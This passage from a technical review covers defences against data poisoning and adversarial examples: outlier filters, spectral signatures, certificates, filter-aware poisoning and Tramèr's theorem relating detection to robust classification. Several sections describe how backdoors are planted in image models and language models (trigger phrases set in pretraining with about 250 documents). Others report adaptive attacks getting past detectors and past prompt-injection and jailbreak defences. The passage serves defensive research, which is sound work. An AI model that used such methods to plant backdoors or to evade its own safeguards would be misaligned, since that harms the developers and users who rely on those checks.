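The difference matters more when there are many measurements. With 1,000 more that have no bearing on spam, each with a variance of 1, the squared distance of a legitimate email from its centre averages about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Moving 3 units towards the spam centre adds only 9, which is too little for the sphere rule to detect. The slab rule avoids this problem by ignoring the irrelevant measurements, but it therefore also passes an email that is highly abnormal in every one of them. Steinhardt and colleagues use both rules together.

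### Training loss, neighbours and leftover variation

A third rule trains a model on everything, poison included, and discards the examples it fits worst. For the linear classifiers that Koh and colleagues use, the measure of fit is the hinge loss,

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta^\top x)$$

where $y$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and $\theta^\top x$ is the model's score. If an email labelled spam (+1) scores 2, its loss is 0. At a score of 0.4 the loss is 0.6, and at −1.5, on the wrong side of the boundary, it is 2.5. This resembles the slab rule, except that training finds the relevant direction.

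A genuine bank message that reads like fraud will have a high loss, although it may be the kind of example that would improve the model. Poisoned examples may have a low loss because the model used to calculate it has already trained on them.

Koh and colleagues test two further rules. One discards the examples that are farthest from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The other finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data, and discards examples that lie far from the space those directions span. The second rule's premise is that legitimate data vary in a limited number of ways and that poison adds other kinds of variation.

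### The main direction of variation in internal features

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from nearly the opposite premise, that the poison itself produces the main direction of variation. They work with a neural network's internal features, because training gives the network a reason to amplify anything that predicts the label, and a backdoor trigger predicts it very well. The procedure has five steps:

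1. Train a network on the whole set, poison included.
2. For each example in a class, record the features $R(x)$ from a late layer, and subtract the class average $\hat{R}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared departure in that direction, $\tau = \big((R(x) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and train a new network from scratch.

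For each class, the procedure removes 1.5 times the maximum number of examples that the developer thinks could be poisoned. The developer has to guess this maximum because the procedure doesn't provide it.

The arithmetic of variance explains why a small group can dominate the direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, the covariance of the mixture is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

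where $\Delta$ is the gap between the averages of the two groups. Suppose each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, 5% of the class is poisoned, and the gap is 11. The last term adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 121, or about 5.7, along the line between the groups. That direction then has a variance of 6.7, against 1 in every other, so it is the one the procedure finds.

The Mahalanobis distance would do worse here if the developer computed it from the same poisoned class, because it divides by the variance, which the poisoned examples inflate. The squared distance to the centre of the poisoned group falls from 121 when measured against clean reference data to about 16 when measured against the mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

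Tran and colleagues prove that the method works when the squared gap is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. Some threshold then has a detection rate above $1 - \varepsilon$ and a false-rejection rate below $\varepsilon$. The condition requires a gap of about 11 standard deviations with 5% poison and 24.5 with 1%, so the proof needs a larger gap when poison is rarer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may succeed at smaller gaps.

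"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" tested a method that removes training images with outlying internal representations and then retrains the network. The test used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and added 250 or 500 mislabelled images that carried a small mark. In most runs, ten or fewer of these poisoned images survived the removal. In the worst run, 57 of 250 aeroplanes labelled as birds survived, but retraining still reduced the share of marked test images classified as birds from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The same method failed when applied to raw pixels, because the mark was too faint to detect in them.

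The developer doesn't know which class is poisoned, so the published procedure removes examples from all of them. If the developer assumes at most 250 poisoned images per class, the procedure removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. If the attacker targeted one class, at most 250 of these are poisoned, so the procedure also discards at least 3,500 legitimate images, 7% of the original 50,000. The networks' accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93%, but an average over 10,000 test images would barely change if accuracy fell only on a rare kind of image.

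Tran and colleagues tested the method on a more varied class by merging cats and dogs into one class called "pets". The method still removed every poisoned car image labelled as a pet. This suggests that it can handle classes made up of two large groups. A small, distinctive group of legitimate images is harder to distinguish from poison, because the covariance formula applies to both in the same way.

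*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that several parties train jointly, still uses this kind of score, but does not square it and flags examples that score far above the average. The sign of $v$ is arbitrary because $v$ and $-v$ describe the same line, so an unsquared score could rank poisoned examples at the bottom instead of the top.

### What the 2017 certificate guarantees

Testing a rule on known attacks can't show how it would fare against one that nobody has tried. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated an approximate limit on the damage from any attack of a given size. In their analysis, the developer removes every example outside a permitted region $\mathcal{F}$ and then trains a classifier. Let $\bar{L}(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the clean data, and let the attacker add poison equal to a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean data.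 The limit is

$$U(\theta) = \bar{L}(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

In the second term, every poisoned example sits at the point in the permitted region where the loss is highest. Suppose the developer knows of a model whose average clean loss is 0.03 and whose loss is at most 0.2 anywhere in the region. With 30% poison, its total loss can't exceed 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09, wherever in the region the attacker puts the poison. Training minimizes total loss, so the trained model's total loss can't exceed 0.09 either. Its clean loss can't be higher than its total loss, because no example has a negative loss.

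The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Loss on new inputs must be close to loss on the clean training data, which requires plenty of data and a model that doesn't overfit.
- Removing legitimate outliers must barely affect the model. When Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate the two rules, they set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each rule alone discards 30% of legitimate examples. Whether that is harmless depends on the data.
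- The loss must be convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley and training reliably reaches the bottom. This holds for the linear classifiers in the study but not for neural networks.
- The poison must not be able to move the permitted region. For the sphere and slab rules, this means that the developer knows the true class centres.

The calculation also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to assess a rule at the design stage. It gives a bound only on average loss, and a backdoor or an attack on one chosen input can succeed while leaving average loss almost unchanged.

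With the true centres and 30% poison, the certificate limited the error rate to 7% on images of the digits 1 and 7, and to 10% on photographs of dogs and fish. No attack the researchers tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset. Film reviews from IMDB were much harder to protect. Poison equal to 3% of the data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the rules used the true centres. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gives an attacker many ways to make poison that the rules accept.

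A real developer has to calculate the centres from the poisoned data. When the centres were calculated this way, 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on dogs and fish. The researchers could still certify both datasets when the poison was 5% or less.

Poisoned examples can shift the average used to detect them. Suppose 1,000 legitimate values of a single measurement average 0, and an attacker adds 300 values of 10. The average moves to 2.3. The attacker's values are now 7.7 from the average, while a legitimate value of −6 is 8.3 from it, so a rule that discards the values farthest from the average would discard the legitimate value first.

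### Poison designed with the filter in mind

Koh and colleagues tested attackers who planned for all five rules in their study (sphere, slab, training loss, nearest neighbours and leftover variation). The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the developer applied the rules before training a linear classifier. Error rose from 3% to 24% on a collection of Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB reviews. In the versions of these datasets that Steinhardt and colleagues used, 3% would be about 124 emails or 750 reviews.

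None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the same rules, so a developer who had tested only those attacks would have concluded that the rules worked.

These experiments favor the attacker, who has full knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the developer's procedure. Nobody inspects the examples by eye, though a person might notice that some of the poisoned text makes no sense. Still, Koh and colleagues found that each poisoned example could look normal by the rules' measures, and that none needed a high training loss. This undermines the assumption behind removal, that poison must look different to do harm. Anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as faulty sensor readings, but an attacker can coordinate a whole set of examples.

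Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, report a similar failure for targeted poisoning of neural networks. Their attack makes a model misclassify one chosen image. The poisoned training images keep their correct labels, and in the filtering experiment no pixel value changes by more than 16 steps out of 255. The researchers poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10 and removed the examples that looked most anomalous. These are averages over six runs:

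| | Poisoned removed | Clean removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly filter, removing 10% | 248 | 252 |
| Random removal of 10% | 200 | 300 |
| Anomaly filter, removing 20% | 467 | 533 |
| Random removal of 20% | 400 | 600 |

Removing 10% means removing 500 images, so the filter covers 5,000, the size of one CIFAR-10 class. The poisoned images make up 4% of the whole set, or 2,000 images. Random removal takes two poisoned images for every three clean ones, which is consistent with all 2,000 being in that class. If so, removing 10% gives a detection rate of 12.4% and a false-rejection rate of 8.4%. Removing 20% raises these rates to about 23% and 18%, but lowers the poisoned share of the class only from 40% to 38%.

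Geiping and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which adds noise to each training step so that no single example has much influence on the model. This defence doesn't require picking out suspicious examples. It weakened the attack, but reducing its success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20 percentage points.

### Whether a backdoor differs from a natural feature

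These attacks succeed against particular rules, and a better rule might stop them. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no rule can detect backdoors in general without an assumption about the attack or the data.

Researchers planted a backdoor in ImageNet by pasting computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats. The labels stayed correct because the images still showed cats, but the trained model associated hats with cats, and adding a hat to a photograph of something else pushed its answer towards "cat". The researchers also found that adding a tennis ball to an ordinary ImageNet photograph can make a model answer "tennis ball", even though nobody planted that trigger. This happens because of how the tennis ball class looks in the data. Antlers have the same effect for the deer class in CIFAR-10.

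Suppose one developer collects 200 photographs of cats in hats from a website where people dress up their pets, and another receives the same 200 photographs from an attacker. The two training sets are identical, so any rule that uses only the data will give the same result for both and be wrong about one. To tell them apart, a developer needs further information, such as where the photographs came from, or an assumption about what attackers do.

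One reply is that real attackers will rarely produce identical data, and the pasted hats were only somewhat realistic. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this but expect better editing to make such images look unmodified. Another reply is that developers should want to remove natural triggers too, since attackers can exploit them just as well, but removing every photograph of a tennis ball would leave the model unable to recognise one.

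On this view, each existing defence relies on an assumption and fails when that assumption is false. Spectral signatures require poisoned and clean examples to be separable in the network's features. Other methods require that the trigger be small, or that poisoned examples not help the model classify clean ones. The hat violates the assumption about size, and correctly labelled poisoned examples can violate the one about helpfulness.

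Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, let $g(k)$ be the average output of the model on examples with some feature, after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours an example's label. The strength is the gain from one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

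If the margin is 0.50 after 200 examples and 0.51 after 201, the strength is 0.01. A successful backdoor must have high strength at some value of $k$, because the trigger has no effect on the model's output when $k$ is 0 but controls it once $k$ reaches the number of examples the attacker planted. If a natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and the developer would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one.

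To estimate strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half the dataset, and measured how including each example affected the results for every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another, removed the 10% of examples that appeared most often in these groups, and retrained. In one experiment with a lot of poison, they removed 20%. The table covers four of their eight experiments and gives accuracy on test images carrying the trigger.

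| Poisoned examples | No removal | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, wrong labels | 19.9% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| 5%, wrong labels | 10.7% | 13.3% | 83.7% |
| 5%, correct labels | 41.9% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| 10%, correct labels | 52.1% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

Spectral signatures did far worse against poisoned images with wrong labels in the tests by Khaddaj and colleagues than in those by Tran and colleagues. The amount of poison may be part of the reason. Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of the whole training set (2,500 images), while Tran and colleagues poisoned 5% of a single class (250 images). The networks also differed, and Khaddaj and colleagues used their own version of the method.

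The new method reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When 1.5% of the training set is poisoned, removing 10% of the set discards at least 4,250 legitimate images. An earlier defence, which assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help a model classify clean ones, did about as well in seven of the eight experiments and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less.

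The assumption failed in one experiment. With 5% of the data poisoned and subsets containing half the data, the model learnt the trigger so thoroughly that further examples of it made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by using subsets containing 30% of the data. They found the cause by examining the strength of the backdoor they had planted, but a developer couldn't do this without knowing which examples were poisoned.

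The method also cannot identify a clean training set, because some feature is always the strongest. Khaddaj and colleagues note that a rare dog breed behaves like a strong feature, since accuracy on that breed improves quickly with each additional picture.

### When 250 documents are enough

Training 100,000 networks is feasible for tiny photographs but not for a large language model. Simpler filters also face a difficulty, because an attack may need very few poisoned documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest experiments up to that time on poisoning during pretraining (the long first stage of a language model's training). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion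 parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were not enough, and the researchers tested no number in between. When they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

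The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the 13-billion-parameter model trained on.

That is a poor match for a filter that discards a fixed percentage. Suppose ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, and the filter discards the most suspicious 1%. Suppose also that it ranks all 250 poisoned documents above every ordinary one.

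| Model size | Training documents | Discarded at 1% | Legitimate documents lost per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 7.1 million | 71,000 | about 285 |
| 13 billion parameters | 155 million | 1.55 million | about 6,200 |

The loss grows with the size of the training set, while the number of poisoned documents stays the same. To discard only those documents from the larger set, the developer would have to know in advance that there were 250 and set the cut-off at about one document in 620,000.

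A filter that ranks documents no better than chance would remove two or three of the 250 poisoned documents if it discarded 1% of the training data. It would have to discard 60% of the data to leave only 100 poisoned documents, the number that failed in the experiments. A filter that detects 60% of poisoned documents would also leave 100 while discarding far less legitimate data, but an attacker who expected it could insert 625 documents and still have 250 left.

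The proof behind spectral signatures is also of little use when poison makes up only 0.00016% of the data, because it requires poisoned and clean examples to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart.

The gibberish in this experiment might be easy to find by other means. Random tokens have extremely high perplexity, so a filter that scored documents window by window would probably rank those containing gibberish near the top, along with some legitimate ones. But Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and fluent German does not have such high perplexity. They did not test filters on either backdoor, and they list data filtering as a subject for further work.

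Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not examine whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that companies apply afterwards. Backdoors that produce more complicated behaviour than gibberish may also need more poisoned documents. However, Souly and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment in which another group taught a model a response to a secret prompt without putting that response in the training text, so a developer could not have found it by searching the text.

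## Whether detection holds against an attacker who knows the screen

An *adaptive attacker* knows the screen and designs inputs to get past it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe a process in which the defender fully defines the defence before the attacker constructs an attack on it. The attacker can use everything they know about the defence and is limited only by the threat model, which specifies what attackers know and what they may change. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can construct a new attack.

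Koh and colleagues gave their poisoning attacker this advantage over filters for training data. Most of the results described so far for running models come from fixed attacks, and a test against fixed attacks gives only an upper bound on protection. Write $D(a)$ for the screen's detection rate against attack $a$, $A$ for all the attacks that the threat model allows, and $T$ for the few that researchers have tried. Then

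$$\min_{a \in A} D(a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in T} D(a)$$

because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on an attack in $T$, and may know a better one. Trying more attacks can lower the measured figure but never raise it.

Even a measured detection rate can overstate how well a screen works if researchers average the results for each attack separately. Suppose two attacks each get 10 of 100 images past a screen, with no images in common. The screen detects 90% of the images from each attack, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image gets 20 past it. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence on each image by the attack that does best against it.

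### Ten detectors re-tested in 2017

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge does not know there is a detector. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge also has the detector's parameters.

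Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the attacker with zero knowledge, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than most of the original papers had. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and falsely rejected 28% of legitimate ones. Another detector, which rejects an image if it fails any of several checks, rejected 92% of legitimate handwritten digits and 98% of legitimate CIFAR-10 images.

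The maximum mean discrepancy test failed at this level too. Grosse and colleagues had usually needed no more than 50 attacked inputs to detect a difference, but Carlini and Wagner detected none with 100 attacked digits. On CIFAR-10, they detected none even after attacking all 10,000 images in the test set. The better attack left too small a trace in the pixel values, even though it was not designed to evade detection. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to work at all.

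Researchers have since made such a modification by comparing the classifier's internal features instead of pixels. Zhou and colleagues report that this version of the discrepancy flagged 59% of attacked batches of 20 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 91% of batches of 100, though not necessarily under the same attack. So the 2017 result counts against the test as Grosse and colleagues applied it, but does not rule out every use of the statistic.

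With perfect knowledge, the attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple data. Carlini and Wagner measured protection by how much more the attacker had to change an image, using the average $L_2$ distance from the original:

| What the detector examines | Data | Average change, no detector | Average change, with detector |
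|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for attacked images | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| The image, using a separate network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| The classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| How common the last layer's features are | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Whether the answer survives random changes to the network | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Whether the answer survives random changes to the network | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

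People begin to notice something odd about a digit when the change reaches about 3.8. None of the changes to CIFAR-10 images was visible, including the fivefold increase in the last row.

That last detector, which randomly switches off parts of the classifier, also shows how easily a test can mislead. It caught 60% of attacked images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt with perfect knowledge, and they would have reported it as fairly robust if they had stopped there. Their second attempt succeeded 98% of the time.

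Secrecy helped very little. Against the detector with an extra class, an attacker with limited knowledge succeeded with 98% of digits, the same rate as with no detector. The average change required rose from 5.1 to 5.3.

One detector worked because of a quirk in images of handwritten digits, whose border pixels are nearly always exactly 0. Most attacks happen to make those pixels slightly positive, but an attacker who knew this could leave them unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and natural CIFAR-10 images by the detector's measure.

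### The log-odds test and later re-tests

The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues, which measures how a classifier's output changes under random noise, appeared two years later and was also defeated within months. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) assumed an attacker who knows the whole defence and can change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255. When the test used enough noise and rejected 1% of legitimate images, it caught about 97% of images from an attack that ignored it. Against an attack that took the test into account, it never caught more than 2.2%, even when allowed to reject 5% of legitimate images.

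Roth and colleagues had considered an attacker who knew about the noise. When Hosseini and colleagues repeated the attack Roth's group had suggested, the test still caught between 49% and 88% of adversarial images at a 5% false rejection rate, depending on the amount of noise. An adaptive evaluation that uses the wrong attack can therefore be nearly as misleading as having no adaptive evaluation.

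The obvious fix is to train a new detector on the images that got past the old one. Hosseini and colleagues did this, and the new detector caught 62.7% of such images while wrongly rejecting 5% of legitimate ones. Once the attacker knew about the new detector, detection fell to 1.7%. They then alternated attack and retraining for many rounds, and the final detector caught 2.9%. They concluded that no detector can rely on a classifier's raw scores, but experiments with one small type of detector can't establish such a general claim.

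*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a second re-test of the log-odds method, in which the attacker again had full knowledge of the defence and the method again failed. The researchers who ran the re-test blamed the common misconception that a test built around certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

By 2020, most researchers were attacking their own defences before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen recent defences, not all of them detectors, whose designers had tried to evaluate them against adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on every defence, and they argue that nobody can automate this kind of evaluation, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. If they are right, withstanding a standard set of attacks, however large, does not show that a defence would withstand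 an attack designed for it.

Attackers have also got past published defences for language models. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies. In one, adaptive attackers got past each of eight defences against prompt injection more than half the time. In the other, researchers reported attack success rates above 90% in tests of twelve defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) finds the same pattern in systems that let a language model look up documents before it answers.

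Batch tests have held up better so far. Zhou and colleagues tried their own test, USAD, against an attacker who knew its statistics and tried to keep them low, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The attack reduced the share of ten-image batches flagged by the variance statistic from 100% to 19%, but the share flagged by the noise statistic only fell from 49% to 39%. The two combined still flagged 82% of batches of ten and practically all batches of 20 or more. However, every image in these batches was hostile, and nobody outside the team appears to have tried to break the test yet. An attacker who knows about the test could also send one hostile image among many ordinary ones, which USAD rarely detects even without an adaptive attack.

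### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, if computing time is ignored, detection can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as robust classification can. Many researchers had thought detection was the easier task, because a screen only has to flag an altered image, while a robust classifier has to identify what the image showed before the attack.

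In the theorem, a detector $f_{\text{det}}$ means a classifier and its screen together. It returns either a label or the symbol $\bot$, for "reject". Let $d$ be any measure of distance, and let $x$ be a legitimate input with true label $y$. The detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if

$$f_{\text{det}}(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\text{det}}(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ whenever } d(x, \hat{x}) \le \epsilon$$

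To be robust on a legitimate input $x$, a classifier with a screen must label $x$ correctly and must either reject or correctly label every perturbed version within distance $\epsilon$. An ordinary classifier cannot reject inputs, so it is robust on $x$ only if it labels every version within that distance correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of legitimate inputs on which a system is robust.

The theorem states that anyone with a detector that has a certain robust accuracy at distance $\epsilon$ can build a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly perturbed input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works like this:

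1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, give that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for any input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and give the label of $x'$.
3. If no such input exists, guess.

To see why this works, take an input $x$ on which the detector is robust at $\epsilon$, and let an attacker move it by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is sure to find something, because the original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search might come across some other $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route) gives

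$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector must either reject $x'$ or label it correctly. The search keeps only inputs that the detector accepts, so the classifier gives the right label.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If one or two bits flip, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither of these. If only one bit flips, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearest valid message. For example, 010 is one flip from 000 and two from 111, so the receiver reads it as 000. In the theorem, legitimate inputs correspond to valid messages, and the perturbation corresponds to the errors.

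Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector with the same robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input within $\epsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 review has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, so this construction would give a detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255. The detector would also reject or mislabel nearly 25% of untouched images, while the classifier alone mislabels only 6.4% of them.

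### What published detectors were claiming

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with claims from two imaginary papers about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Specialists would doubt this at once, because the best known figure was about 79%, from a 2021 classifier trained without extra data. The second is that a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, which seems more modest because detection sounds easier. The two claims are equivalent under the theorem, apart from computing time.

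The 79% figure is probably out of date. RobustBench offers no direct replacement because it ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255. The best model in Bunzel's review has an accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 and 93.6% on untouched images, so its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between the two. A claim of 90% at 4/255 might therefore surprise specialists less today. The 75.28% figure does allow a firm comparison at a larger limit, since a claim of more than 75.28% for detection at 16/255 implies a classifier more robust than any that Bunzel reviewed.

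Tramèr applied the same check to 14 published detectors. Most papers report separate error rates, so he added up the false-rejection rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. The result can only understate the claimed robustness, because one input may count towards two of the errors. For a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, for example, these three rates were 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ limit of 4.0. That leaves 56%, which implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a limit of 2.0, where the best known figure was 10%.

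The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier much more robust than any then known, though none of the papers claimed to have found one. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, which aren't adapted to the detector. Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but Tramèr thinks it very likely that stronger ones would break their detector.

The log-odds test was one of the two exceptions. Tramèr put its robust accuracy at 66% or more at 8/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255. Roth and colleagues' headline results would have given about 95%, so he presumably used their figures for an attacker who knows about the noise. Hosseini and colleagues had already broken the test. The check can expose an implausible claim, but a detector that passes it may still be useless.

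### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only when the attacker's changes stay within a limit on a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks meet this condition. The theorem does not cover stickers and other patches, because researchers measure a patch by the size of one connected block of pixels. Changing a block in one corner and then a block in the opposite corner does not produce a single block of twice the size, so the last step of the proof fails. The theorem also does not cover prompt injection, which has no distance limit.

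So patch detectors may be able to succeed, and some seem to. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared several defences against attackers with full knowledge, who hardly affected PAD but easily bypassed SAC. *SpaNN* (2025) reports that an attacker could make a patch harder for its detector to find, but that the patch then lost its effect on the model faster than the detection rate fell. The same attack reduced the performance of two older detectors, for which it was not designed, to well below what their own papers had reported against adaptive attackers.

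The theorem also concerns the worst case, in which the detector must handle every perturbation within the limit. A narrower claim, such as "our screen caught 95% of images from these three attacks", implies no breakthrough and may be accurate. But the twelve implausible results are a reason not to treat such figures as evidence of protection against attackers in general.

Rejecting an untouched input counts as an error, just like mislabelling it. Without this rule, a detector that rejected everything would be perfectly robust. The proof also needs the rule, because the search in the second step is guaranteed to find the original input only if the detector accepts it. An operator willing to reject many untouched inputs can therefore detect many more attacks without contradicting the theorem, although a detector that rejects 20% of untouched inputs can never have a robust accuracy above 80%.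 The theorem also can't account for cases where a rejection matters less to the operator than a wrong answer, such as when a reviewer looks at everything the screen rejects.

The last assumption is unlimited computation. With perturbations limited to 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, so the search may have to cover about $10^{2931}$ images. A good detector may therefore imply only a classifier that nobody could run. Tramèr argues that this would still be a breakthrough, because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, even slow ones. Existing methods reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but fail on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. He acknowledges that this evidence is not proof.

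Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a set limit can succeed on a given input, fit Tramèr's view quite well. The best certified classifier he found had 39% robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those limits, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### A verifier trained against adaptive attacks

A detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested against attackers with full knowledge makes much more modest claims. They leave the original classifier unchanged and add a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. They then train the verifier to recover the original label of attacked images while continuing to label ordinary ones correctly. Once the system is in use, the score for an input $x$ is

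$$A(x) = 1 - \pi(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's answer and $\pi(\hat{y} \mid x)$ is the probability that the verifier gives to it. If the classifier answers "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.03, the score is 0.97.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each class so that 5% of legitimate images exceed it. On new images, the false-rejection rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%. The attackers knew both networks and the rule, and aimed for a particular wrong label. The table gives averages over three training runs, with detection rates measured at exactly 1% or 5% false rejections.

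| Data | $L_\infty$ attack, 1% false rejections | $L_\infty$ attack, 5% false rejections | $L_2$ attack, 5% false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 24.8% | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| Larger photographs (STL-10) | 29.0% | 46.9% | 62.0% |

The $L_\infty$ attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Two further attacks with the same limit, which were not used to train the verifier, gave nearly identical results. Four simpler scores, including the classifier's own confidence and a simplified Mahalanobis distance, did far worse when the attackers targeted them directly. At a 5% false rejection rate, none caught more than 2.4% of attacked images on any of the three collections.

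The verifier nearly always missed $L_2$ attacks on the two collections of small images, perhaps partly because those attacks could make larger changes than it had trained on. Changing all 3,072 values of a small image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.7, and these attackers could go up to 3.0. STL-10 photographs normally have nine times as many values, so if the researchers kept them at full size, an $L_2$ change of 3.0 was well within the verifier's training range. Whatever the reason, an attacker who knows about the weakness will choose the kind of change that the verifier misses.

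The activation "signatures" in the paper's title are patterns of internal activity that distinguish real members of a class from attacked images, and they guide the choice of training examples. They do not seem to improve security. A version without them let through 51% of the $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, and the full version let through 57%. They did help the verifier label untouched images more accurately. The main security gain came from training on adaptive attacks. In one experiment without it, 99.8% of attacks got through, and the area under the ROC curve fell to about 1%, which means attacked images scored as more normal than legitimate ones.

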